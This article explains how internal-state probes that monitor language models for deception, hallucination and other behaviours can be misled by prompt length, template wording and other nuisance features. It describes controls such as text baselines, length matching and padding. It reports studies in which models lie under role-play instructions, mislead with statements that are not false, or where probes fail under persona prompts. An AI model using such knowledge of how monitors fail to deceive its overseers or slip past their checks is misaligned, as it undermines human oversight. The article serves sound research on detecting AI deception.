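# Testing whether an internal-state detector reads the behaviour or the prompt: controls for length, encoding and memorisation in language model monitoring

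## What an internal-state detector reads, and how a confound enters

An internal-state detector, or white-box monitor, is a classifier that takes a language model's internal values as input and scores how likely a target behaviour is, for instance that the model is deceiving its user, inventing a fact or about to make an error. Researchers want such detectors because a false answer can look like any other answer, and because a small classifier takes far less computation to run than a second language model that grades the first one's output. To build one, they collect examples with and without the behaviour, record the internal values, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The groups usually differ in other respects too. The examples of deception may have longer prompts, different words or another layout, and each of these leaves a trace in the internal values, so a classifier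 can score perfectly by using such traces alone.

A small study of lying illustrates the problem. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, asked three small chat models simple factual questions in two ways. A model answered correctly when asked plainly, but gave a false answer to the same question after a role-play instruction ("in this story, X is wrong; stay in character"). Nyoma found a very large internal difference between the two cases, but the role-play prompts were also longer. *Rift* is a single-author preprint with between 18 and 40 facts per model in this experiment, so its numbers are weak evidence on their own. However, many other studies elicit deception in much the same way.

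### From prompt to answer

When a user asks a language model for a country's capital, the model's software first splits the question into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A token's vector at one layer is an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Nyoma's study, has 28 layers, so a 30-token prompt yields 840 activations before the model begins to answer.

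Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "Mike Trout plays for the", where the vector for "plays" can take in information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for" or "the". Only the last token has access to the whole text, and the model uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token.

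Attention moves the information between tokens. At each layer the model computes three more vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and mixes in their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Later tokens need the same keys and values, so the model stores them in the KV cache. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports that this cache takes about 500 KB per token for Llama-3.1-405B.

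A run therefore has two phases, which *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes. In the prompt phase, or prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, fills the cache, and produces the first token of the answer. In the generation phase, or decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, computing each using the cached keys and values of all the tokens before it.

Serving software can reuse a stored cache when a new request opens with the same text, a practice that *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes as prefix caching. This works because later text cannot change the internal values of earlier tokens. A detector that reads activations at the end of a prompt is therefore reading values that depend on the prompt and the model's weights, not on what the model goes on to write. If two examples differ at that point, their prompts differ.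 Activations read from the answer also depend on the prompt, because every answer token draws on the prompt's keys and values through the cache.

### The probe and its score

Most of the detectors at issue here are linear probes. A linear probe takes an activation *h* and computes

s = w·h + b

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A higher *s* counts as more likely deception. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two common ways of choosing *w*. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The difference-of-means method needs no search: it subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from the average activation of the deceptive ones and uses the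 result as *w*.

The researcher must also choose where to read *h*. The last prompt token gives the state just before the model answers, and the last answer token gives the state once the answer is complete. The researcher can also average over the answer's tokens, and for a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores. Bajwa and Poesio read only answer tokens for deception, because their system prompt (the standing instruction ahead of the conversation) contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would make detection trivial. This precaution is sensible, but it only keeps the probe from reading the instruction directly, because attention has already carried the instruction's influence into the answer.

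The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive answers the scores 2.1 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.9 and −1.0. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive–honest pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the lower deceptive score were 0.9 instead of 0.4, that pair would be tied and the AUROC would be 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

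AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any quantity that ranks every deceptive example above every honest one gets a perfect score. If the two deceptive prompts had 41 and 38 tokens and the two honest ones had 12 and 11, token count alone would give an AUROC of 1.

### How the longer instruction gets in

Researchers usually write long role-play instructions because models seldom lie when asked to without them. When Nyoma tried social pressure alone, a Qwen model gave in on only 1 of the 27 facts it knew. The instruction produces the lies, and hence the labels. It also adds tokens and a storytelling frame, which change the activations whether or not the model lies. Token count is a nuisance feature here, meaning a property of the input or output that is not the target behaviour but may predict its label. It is also a confound, because it correlates with the label in the data and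 affects the activations.

Suppose that deceiving shifts the activation by a vector *a*, and that the role-play instruction shifts it by a vector *c* whatever the model then answers. (Real shifts need not add this simply.) Every deceptive example has the instruction and every honest one lacks it, so the group averages differ by *a* + *c*, and the difference-of-means probe is w = a + c. The data do not determine how much of *w* is *a*, and the probe would separate the groups even if *a* were zero. In new cases, a lie without the instruction raises the score by w·a = |a|² + a·c, while an honest answer with the instruction raises it by w·c = |c|² + a·c. The honest answer therefore gets the higher deception score whenever *c* is longer than *a*.

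Length can affect Nyoma's main measure even more directly. The measure treats the activations at a layer as a table with one row per token, breaks the table into component patterns ordered by strength, and reports the share of total strength outside the strongest eight, called the residual rank. A table with eight rows or fewer has at most eight such patterns, so a very short text scores exactly zero whatever the model is doing. On Phi-3-mini, the average residual rank was 0.117 for honest answers and 0.300 for lies, with no overlap across 34 facts. Adding an instruction to conceal the lie raised the value again, but Nyoma does not attribute this increase to concealment because that prompt was longer still. Padding the honest prompts with filler to equal length left the separation intact in a test on one model and 20 facts. This suggests that length is not the whole explanation, but the test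 did not control for differences in wording.

Wording matters most for the linear probe in the same paper. Nyoma trained it on lies about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 every time, so the probe is unlikely to have learned only something specific to one subject. But every lie came with the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template.

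### Three relations between length and lying

Whether a researcher should remove a nuisance feature depends on why it correlates with the behaviour. In Nyoma's data, the instruction that produced the label also affects the prompt length, and the correlation exists only in the dataset. Nobody expects prompts that make a deployed model lie to be longer by the length of a role-play template. Selection can create the same kind of correlation. If long instructions happen to elicit lies more often, a researcher who tries many instructions and keeps the ones that work will end up with long prompts on the deceptive side. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats shared causes and selection as the two sources of such non-causal associations.

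A feature can also be a real cause of the behaviour. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception on harmless prompts, deceptive behaviour rose in every model as the questions grew in scope and difficulty. It appeared at a question size of 5 in weaker models such as GPT-4.1-mini and at 20 in stronger ones such as o4-mini. Larger questions normally take more tokens to state. If that holds here, prompt length helps predict deception, and a detector with all length information removed would be less accurate. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that forcing a predictor to ignore a nuisance feature entirely does not in general give the best predictor. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) describes an earlier method that wrongly classifies a causal feature as spurious and trains the classifier to ignore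 it.

The feature may instead be a consequence of the behaviour. A lie may need more words than the truth to be plausible. The closest evidence concerns hallucination, where the model states something false without any sign of intent. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than right ones, and simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. Removing answer length in such a case removes part of the evidence. The finding still weakens the case for a white-box monitor, since anyone can count words without access to the model's internals, so the researcher needs to compare the monitor with a word count.

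A link between a feature and the behaviour that exists only in the dataset should always be removed, because it inflates the score in the experiment and will be absent or different wherever the detector is used. If the feature is a cause or consequence of the behaviour, the link can persist, and whether to hold the feature fixed depends on the question. Someone who wants early warning will let it vary, while someone who wants to know what the activations add beyond it will hold it fixed. Regression can subtract from the activations whatever length predicts, but it does so in the same way under all three relations, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data was produced. This is harder when a feature has two of these relations at once, as when an answer is long partly because it is a lie and partly because the instruction asked for a story.

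### Predicting the label and reading the behaviour

A high AUROC on held-out examples supports the claim that a detector predicts the label on similar data. The claim that it reads the behaviour is stronger, because it implies that the score would still track the behaviour if the prompt, length and wording no longer correlated with it. The label may also be narrower than the behaviour. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so detecting falsehood is not the same as detecting deception.

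Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and the probes did well on subjects that were not in the training data. In an early test for confounds, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b and tried it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, accuracy fell from 0.826 on scientific facts to 0.408 on their negations. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to 0.526. They concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that coincides with truth in the training sentences, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". They also observed that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only where the labelling is right. In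 a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they add that negations are easy to put into a dataset, but other properties that coincide with truth will be harder to remove.

Later work has mostly borne them out, with exceptions.

- *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind generalise poorly to sentences a language model wrote itself.
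- Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probing methods give no reliable direction for truth that carries over between settings.
- In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, deception probes often raised false alarms on open sarcasm and on lines the model was merely reciting or translating.

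However, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the same family of deception probes, built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. The probes can transfer well and still raise frequent false alarms, because the tests for transfer and for false alarms use different honest examples.

Jayabahu's own experiment, another single-author preprint, shows that a low score can also mislead. A model received a secret bit and a reward for reporting it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot separate them. On rival trials, this probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which looks as if the model had hidden what it knew. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the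 same activations. This second probe also had more training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the result shows only that the bit could still be read from the activations.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests the longer-instruction problem most directly. The researchers had models answer questions truthfully as a plain assistant and falsely as a persona such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt alone was enough to tell the true answers from the false ones. They then placed both answers after the persona prompt and scored earlier probes again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the score of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the score of a probe that reads the reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A probe whose training pairs had shared their prompts fell only from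 0.906 to 0.901.

The falls reflect more than reliance on the prompt, because under the persona prompt the true answer is also the less likely one and disobeys the instruction. Obedience had a large effect. When von Klinski and colleagues made the correct answer break a formatting rule and the wrong answer follow it, the probe that had held at 0.901 dropped to 0.032. Better training data can help, since a new probe trained on data that included false answers given on instruction stayed at 0.976 under the persona prompt. But on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for particular confounds almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 under the persona prompt, which von Klinski and colleagues attribute to unidentified confounds.

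## Listing nuisance features and scoring them on their own

A researcher can control for a confound only after identifying it. Before trusting a probe, the researcher therefore lists everything apart from the target behaviour that differs between the positive and negative examples. They then train classifiers on those differences alone, without access to the model's internals. If one of these classifiers scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations hold anything more.

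| Feature | How it can come to predict the label |
|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | The instruction that elicits the behaviour lengthens the prompt |
| Answer tokens | False answers need more explanation, or the instruction asks for a story |
| Characters | Code, numbers and foreign words take more tokens per character, so this count can differ from the token count |
| Source dataset | Positive examples come from one collection and negative ones from another |
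| Template | One class has a role-play or chat layout that the other lacks |
| Number of answer options | Questions with more options draw more wrong answers |
| System-prompt wording | The prompt names the behaviour or assigns a persona |
| Last token | One class ends in a question mark and the other in a full stop, just where many probes take their activation |

Most of these take a few lines of code to record. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a more detailed list for questions: characters, words, digits, commas, capitalised words, whether the question mentions a year and which one, whether it ends in a question mark, and its subject area. A year could matter because questions about obscure events could mention one more often, and a model is more likely to invent answers to those questions.

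Testing each feature for a significant difference between the classes is a poor substitute for training a classifier on it. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts exam questions by what a student must do to answer them, from remembering to creating. They found no significant difference in question length between the levels, but the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value also doesn't measure how well length predicts the level. A classifier trained on length would measure this, and its score could be compared directly with the probe's.

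### From length to a model that reads the text

The lowest baseline always guesses the more common class. If 70% of the examples are honest, it is right 70% of the time, so a probe with 75% accuracy is only 5 percentage points better.

The researcher can score length by ranking the examples by character count and computing the AUROC without fitting anything, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does for probes that detect unsafe prompts. This detects length differences only when one class tends to be longer than the other. Suppose the deceptive prompts have 10 and 40 tokens and the honest ones have 20 and 30. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5, although the rule "under 15 or over 35" separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe might still pick up this rule, because the layers below it are nonlinear and some direction in the activations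 may be high for both very short and very long prompts. The length baseline therefore needs a nonlinear classifier, such as a decision tree. Otherwise, a probe that relies on length in this way will seem to have found something else.

Word counts test whether vocabulary alone predicts the label. The usual method, TF-IDF, turns each prompt into a list with one number per word. In its simplest form, that number is the word's count in the prompt times log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of prompts and *n* is the number containing the word. With 100 prompts, a word found in all of them gets log 1 = 0, and a word found in ten gets log 10, or about 2.3, per occurrence. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. On Nyoma's data, the wording of the role-play instruction would almost certainly be enough for a perfect score.

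A word count ignores word order, so researchers often add pairs of neighbouring words, or short character sequences that capture word endings and spelling. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests single words, word pairs, character sequences and length on the same data splits as the probe. It uses character sequences as the baseline because they did best.

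For a sentence-embedding baseline, a separate model turns the whole text into one vector, and a classifier works from that. Embeddings can capture similarities of meaning that word counts miss, but they are not always the stronger baseline. On the Bloom levels, Raimondi and Gabbrielli got 73% accuracy from TF-IDF and 62% from embeddings, against about 90% from the probes and 16.7% from guessing. Exam questions at each level tend to use particular verbs, such as "define" or "justify", and an embedding may not preserve exact word choice. It is safer to run several baselines and compare the probe with the best. The rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest baseline, and that the number to report is the margin.

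The most demanding comparison is with a second language model that reads the text, either trained on the same labels or prompted for a verdict. If it matches the probe, that score can be achieved without the internals. A match does not show that the probe's success is spurious, because the second model may recognise the lie itself from the conversation.

The same ambiguity affects simpler baselines when they use the answer. A classifier that has only the prompt must rely on features that were there before the behaviour, whether dataset artefacts or real causes, but one that has the answer may pick up the behaviour directly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, TF-IDF on the responses reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B, within 0.03 of the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B it reached 0.84 to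 0.88, and the probe scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. These baseline scores don't show whether sycophantic answers differ in wording because of how the researchers elicited them or because agreeing with someone takes different words from disagreeing.

### Making the baseline strong enough

Comparing a probe only with chance, the weakest baseline, makes the probe look better than it is. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But TF-IDF reaches 54.6%, achieving more than four-fifths of the probe's improvement over chance.

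A fair baseline uses the same text as the probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later events in stories, cuts off the baseline's text at the exact character where it takes the probe's activation. It uses the same data splits and fitting procedure for both, and gives the text classifier embeddings of 3,072 numbers so that its input is nearly as large as the probe's. It claims an advantage for the activations only if they significantly beat two different text representations. Even then, it notes, the text may contain the information in a form that neither representation captures.

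*Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to speak up or stay silent, and compares them with TF-IDF on the input. The probes do only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model reasons, but substantially better afterwards. The later comparison is unequal because TF-IDF is still given only the input, while the activations also reflect the written reasoning, which may state the decision explicitly. It shows that the prompt alone no longer accounts for the probes' success, but a baseline that includes the reasoning text would be needed to show that the activations add anything to the text.

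Tuning the baselines matters as much. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B as a text classifier in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and changing how many batches it processed before each update lowered its AUROC on one dataset from about 0.9 to below 0.7. A researcher who had stopped at the worse setting would have reported a much larger advantage for the probe. Researchers usually tune the probe extensively by trying every layer and keeping the best. *Why2Speak* chooses the layer using only training data, which stops a lucky layer from inflating the test score, but the baselines still need a search of similar size.

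### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it generate pairs of high- and low-stakes situations of similar length, then write messages for each in several languages, lengths, tones and styles. A classifier using only the counts of individual words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" were among the best predictors of high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" among the best predictors of low stakes. The researchers removed the examples with the most predictive words. They also trained probes on one language, length, tone or style and tested them on another, and found no significant effect on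 accuracy.

They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations involving software tools. The probe's average AUROC was 0.916, far better than the best of several word-statistics classifiers trained on the same synthetic examples. This is good evidence that the probe learned more than the vocabulary of its training data. It is weaker evidence that word statistics can't classify the outside datasets, because their vocabulary is very different and such a change hurts word-based classifiers most. Word counts trained on part of each outside dataset might have done much better.

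Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to judge the conversations as a text-reading baseline, averaged 0.929, slightly better than the probe. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4o had assigned the labels by reading the same text. The probe's advantage here is that it needs roughly a millionth of the computation, because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

### Requests with misleading wording

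*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. Its probes use the activation at the end of a user's request to predict three things about the request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes something in an external system. A prediction is correct only if all three parts are right, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. All the classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

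| Classifier | Main test set (920 requests) | Misleading wording (220 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On the main set, the probe beats word counts by 10.8 points but the strongest baseline by only 8.0. Most of what it gets right there could be predicted from the wording. In the second set, each request contains a phrase that suggests a wrong label. For example, one request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On this set the probe's lead grows to 21.8 points, which would be unlikely if it relied only on the same word patterns. Three other models gave similar results.

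The baselines could have been stronger. All three used logistic regression rather than a nonlinear classifier, while the probes had the advantage of a layer chosen separately for each of the three predictions. Just asking a language model would not have helped. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four labelled examples and asked it to classify the main set in words, it got 68.04% right, well below the word-count baseline. A language model needs training or careful prompting to be a demanding baseline.

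### Testing what each source adds

Comparing two separate scores does not show whether the probe and the nuisance features have the same information. For that, the researcher trains a third classifier on both together and calculates two differences on held-out data:

gain from activations = score(nuisance + activations) − score(nuisance)

gain from nuisance = score(nuisance + activations) − score(activations)

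If the gain from activations is near zero, the experiment gives no reason to look inside the model. A positive gain means that the activations help predict the label even when the nuisance features are known. If the score is the average log probability a classifier gives the correct label, then for ideal classifiers the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; A | N). This is the information that the activations *A* carry about the label *Y* once the nuisance features *N* are known. Real classifiers only approximate it. With AUROC, the gain is harder to interpret near the top of the scale, since a baseline of 0.97 leaves room for a gain of at most 0.03.

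In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons on agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many rounds. They wanted to save computation by predicting failure early and stopping the run. Their probe used the activation at the end of each action. The surface classifier used the number of generated tokens, the length of the text so far, the number of earlier rounds with error messages, and how probable the model's own tokens had been, in the current round and before it. They tested three models on two tasks, a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and task.

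At a setting meant to let 95% of the eventually successful runs finish, the probe saved 41.6% of generated tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in the web shop, compared with 9.9% for the surface classifier. For Qwen-2.5-7B in the crafting game, the probe saved 42.2% and the surface classifier 24.8%. Adding the surface features to the probe gave no improvement in any of the six combinations, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that the activations already encode the information in those features. A small contribution could have gone unnoticed, because a single regularised classifier combined the five surface features with thousands of activation values.

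The larger gap is that the feature list contains nothing about the wording of the task. Ruan and colleagues deliberately limited it to features that are simple to compute. In the crafting game, the probe predicted failure for Qwen-2.5-7B after one round with an AUROC of 0.86. It may have detected that the agent was going wrong, or only that the item was hard to craft. Adding TF-IDF features of the task description would help distinguish these two explanations.

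The same test works with a text monitor in place of the nuisance features. The researcher gives a language model the transcript, with and without the probe's scores, and measures the difference in performance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a self-published draft (Denamganaï, 2026), describes how Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim evaluated deception probes this way and called the difference the black-to-white boost. They found a weak boost, and a negative one on the one dataset where the visible text settles whether the statement is true. Denamganaï argues that a white-box monitor can outperform a transcript monitor only on questions that the transcript leaves open. If so, a small boost on easy transcripts does not show that the probe is useless, and researchers should measure the boost where the text is inconclusive. However, Denamganaï also cites a study of seven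 kinds of lie in which every detector did worst when the transcript alone could not reveal the lie.

A positive boost does not prove that the probe found something absent from the text. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores of probes and text monitors on uncertain cases, and the average often beat both, even when the text monitor was weaker than the probe. Averaging two readings of the same text can have that effect if they make different mistakes.

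### Why a better score does not show independence

A probe can beat every baseline and still depend on a nuisance feature, because it may use both the feature and the behaviour. Suppose its score is the sum of two parts, one that tracks lying and one that tracks prompt length. Lies average one standard deviation above honest answers on each part, and the two parts are independent and normally distributed within each class. Each part alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and their sum has an AUROC of 0.84. The probe compares favourably with length, since it scores 0.08 higher and adding length to it gains nothing, but it gains nothing only because it already weights length optimally. On new prompts where length is unrelated to lying, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.69, below the 0.76 that the lying part has alone. If lies instead come with shorter prompts by the same margin, it falls to 0.5.

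Real probes can perform well and still be misled by wording. McKenzie and colleagues' probe far outperformed word statistics, yet it flagged a message about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. It no longer flagged the message when they deleted the word "emergency". Choo and colleagues' probe kept its lead under misleading wording, but its accuracy fell by 33.6 points.

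The result is also inconclusive when the probe and a nuisance feature score equally. On Nyoma's data, a single yes-or-no feature recording the role-play template would have an AUROC of 1.000. No probe could beat that, even one that responded only to lying, so the researcher needs examples that have the template without a lie or a lie without the template.

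## Matching prompts for length

Length is the easiest nuisance feature to control by changing the examples, because a researcher can count it exactly and hold it fixed while building the dataset. How well this works depends on how length affects the detector's input.

### How length enters the activations

A transformer must encode the order of its tokens, so position affects the activations directly. The number of tokens also affects them through attention. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a 10-token prompt and 0.02 in a 50-token prompt, so each token contributes a fifth as much in the longer prompt. A probe that reads only the last prompt token can therefore still detect the prompt's length.

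Averaging over tokens can also make a score depend on length. If token scores vary independently around the same mean, the average of 4 tokens has half the standard deviation of a single score, and the average of 100 tokens has a tenth. Short answers then get the most extreme scores, both high and low, even if no single token's score depends on length. A stock opening phrase also has more weight in a short answer, since five tokens are half of a ten-token answer but a twentieth of a hundred-token one.

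Measures computed from the whole table of activations depend on the table's shape. Nyoma's residual rank is

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

where the singular values σ are the strengths of the component patterns in descending order, and *n* is the number of tokens (assuming there are fewer tokens than numbers in an activation). If all the patterns were equally strong, RR would be 1 − 8/*n*, or 0.80 for 40 tokens and 0.90 for 80. Real patterns differ greatly in strength, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

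### The length of the coming answer

Prompts of equal length can lead to answers of very different lengths, and the activations partly predict the answer's length before the model has written anything. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school maths problems, a probe at the last prompt token predicted the length of the answer with an average error of 42.3 tokens. Always guessing the median length gave an error of 58.7. A regression on the prompt's length and word counts gave 50.5, so the visible text alone provided about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

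Much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten fresh answers to every prompt and predicted each answer's length from the median length of the other nine. Even these predictions were off by 34.8 tokens on average, and a probe that has only the prompt can hardly do better.

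A second probe predicted, at each token of the answer, how many tokens were still to come. Its error was 34.5 tokens, compared with 70.2 from always guessing the median. Because a probe with so many inputs could be fitting noise, the researchers also trained copies of it on shuffled targets. Shuffling the targets across answers gave an error of 66.5. Shuffling them within each answer, so that a probe could learn the answer's typical value but not the position in it, gave 67.6. The low error therefore depends on a real link between the activations and the remaining length. The study included only answers that ended on their own within 1,024 tokens, and it does not show that the model uses this information. The result agrees with *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which small nonlinear probes predicted answer length from the prompt's activations and still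 worked, less accurately, on a different dataset.

Answer length can strongly predict errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length alone predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths problems and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A probe at the end of the prompt might therefore predict errors just by predicting long answers, even if every prompt had the same number of tokens. Matching answer lengths as well would test this, but it would also discard real evidence if errors make answers longer.

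### Five ways to equalise length

Prompts should be matched by the number of tokens the monitored model receives, including those its chat template adds. Prompts with equal character counts can have different token counts. If English prose averages four characters per token and code averages three, 240 characters make 60 tokens of prose but 80 of code. Matching only the average token count is not enough either, as shown by the earlier example in which one set had prompts of 10 and 40 tokens and the other had prompts of 20 and 30.

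The most direct method is to write prompts with the same token count for both classes, which usually means giving the honest examples their own instruction. Nyoma came close to this with a bluffing game in which one prompt asked the model to make the user believe something false and the other asked it to help a teammate. The prompts were nearly equal in length, and every lie still had a higher residual rank than the honest answer about the same fact. However, rewritten prompts may not elicit the behaviour. Only 24 of 35 facts in this game were usable for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 of 35 for Phi-3-mini, because the model had to know the answer and choose to lie about it. Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, so a study of several models needs a version of the prompts for each.

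Researchers can control for length without changing the text by pairing each deceptive example with honest ones of the same token count, then reporting how often the deceptive one scores higher. Any part of the score that depends only on length is equal within a pair and cancels out. The probe in the earlier example, whose score was the sum of a lying part and a length part, had an AUROC of 0.84. On exact-length pairs, its AUROC would be 0.76, the same as for the lying part alone. The drawback is that unmatched examples are discarded. If every role-play prompt is longer than every direct question, there are no pairs. If the lengths overlap only slightly, the pairs consist of unusually short deceptive examples and unusually long honest ones, which may not represent the rest.

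If too few examples have an exact length match in the other class, the researcher can sort the examples into length bins and draw equal numbers from both classes in each bin. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses 30 such bins, though it measures length in characters rather than tokens. Binning keeps more data than exact matching but controls length less tightly. For example, a bin from 60 to 100 tokens might hold honest prompts of about 65 tokens and deceptive ones of about 95, and length would then predict the label perfectly within that bin. Retraining the length baseline on the matched data will show whether its score has fallen to chance.

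Truncation cuts every example to the same number of tokens. Cutting the end of a prompt can remove the question, and cutting the start can remove the instruction that produced the lie. The model may answer the shortened prompt differently, so the researcher has to rerun the model and relabel its answers. Truncating answers is safer, because activations at the first 20 answer tokens do not depend on the tokens after them. But it discards any lie that comes later. It also leaves some information about length in the activations, since Merzouk and colleagues' second probe could estimate from them how much of the answer remained.

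Padding adds filler to the shorter prompts. It is the simplest option because it keeps every example and all of the original wording, but the model processes the filler too. Software that runs several prompts at once also pads them, and it masks the padding so that the other tokens don't attend to it. Masked padding doesn't remove the difference in length, and unmasked padding can change the activations. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts for ten models. The activations shifted strongly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and three other models, while the Gemma models were resistant. Forgetting the mask can therefore create a length confound, because the shortest prompts in a batch get the most padding.

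### When the raw comparison misleads

Exact-length pairs can also show that a probe detects more than length, even when a simple baseline seems to beat it. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, trained probes to predict, from a sentence's embedding, how many separate statements human annotators would find in it. Longer sentences usually contain more statements, and across 539 test sentences the token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the annotators' count. Two of the three probes did worse, at 0.768 and 0.789, and the third did only slightly better, at 0.827. By this measure, the embeddings add little to a token count.

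The researchers then formed 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal token counts but different numbers of statements. The probes put 67% to 71% of the pairs in the right order, while token count could not order any of them. A rule-based counter that uses parts of speech had done fairly well in the raw comparison, with a correlation of 0.659, but it ordered only 41.6% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The reported margins of error are probably too narrow, because Li and colleagues resampled the pairs as if they were independent, although each sentence appears in nearly nine pairs on average. Wider margins are unlikely to change the finding that the probes beat chance, since they did so by a large amount. A probe that performs worse than token count overall may therefore still contain information that token count lacks.

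### A padding test with a perfect score

Nyoma's main test for length padded the prompts for 20 geography facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before padding, lies had an average residual rank of 0.238 and honest answers 0.160. Nyoma then added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of each honest prompt until its token count matched the corresponding lie's, which raised the honest average to 0.179. This shrank the gap by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059. The AUROC was 1.000 before and after padding, and *Rift* concludes that the separation is unchanged and that prompt length is ruled out as a confound.

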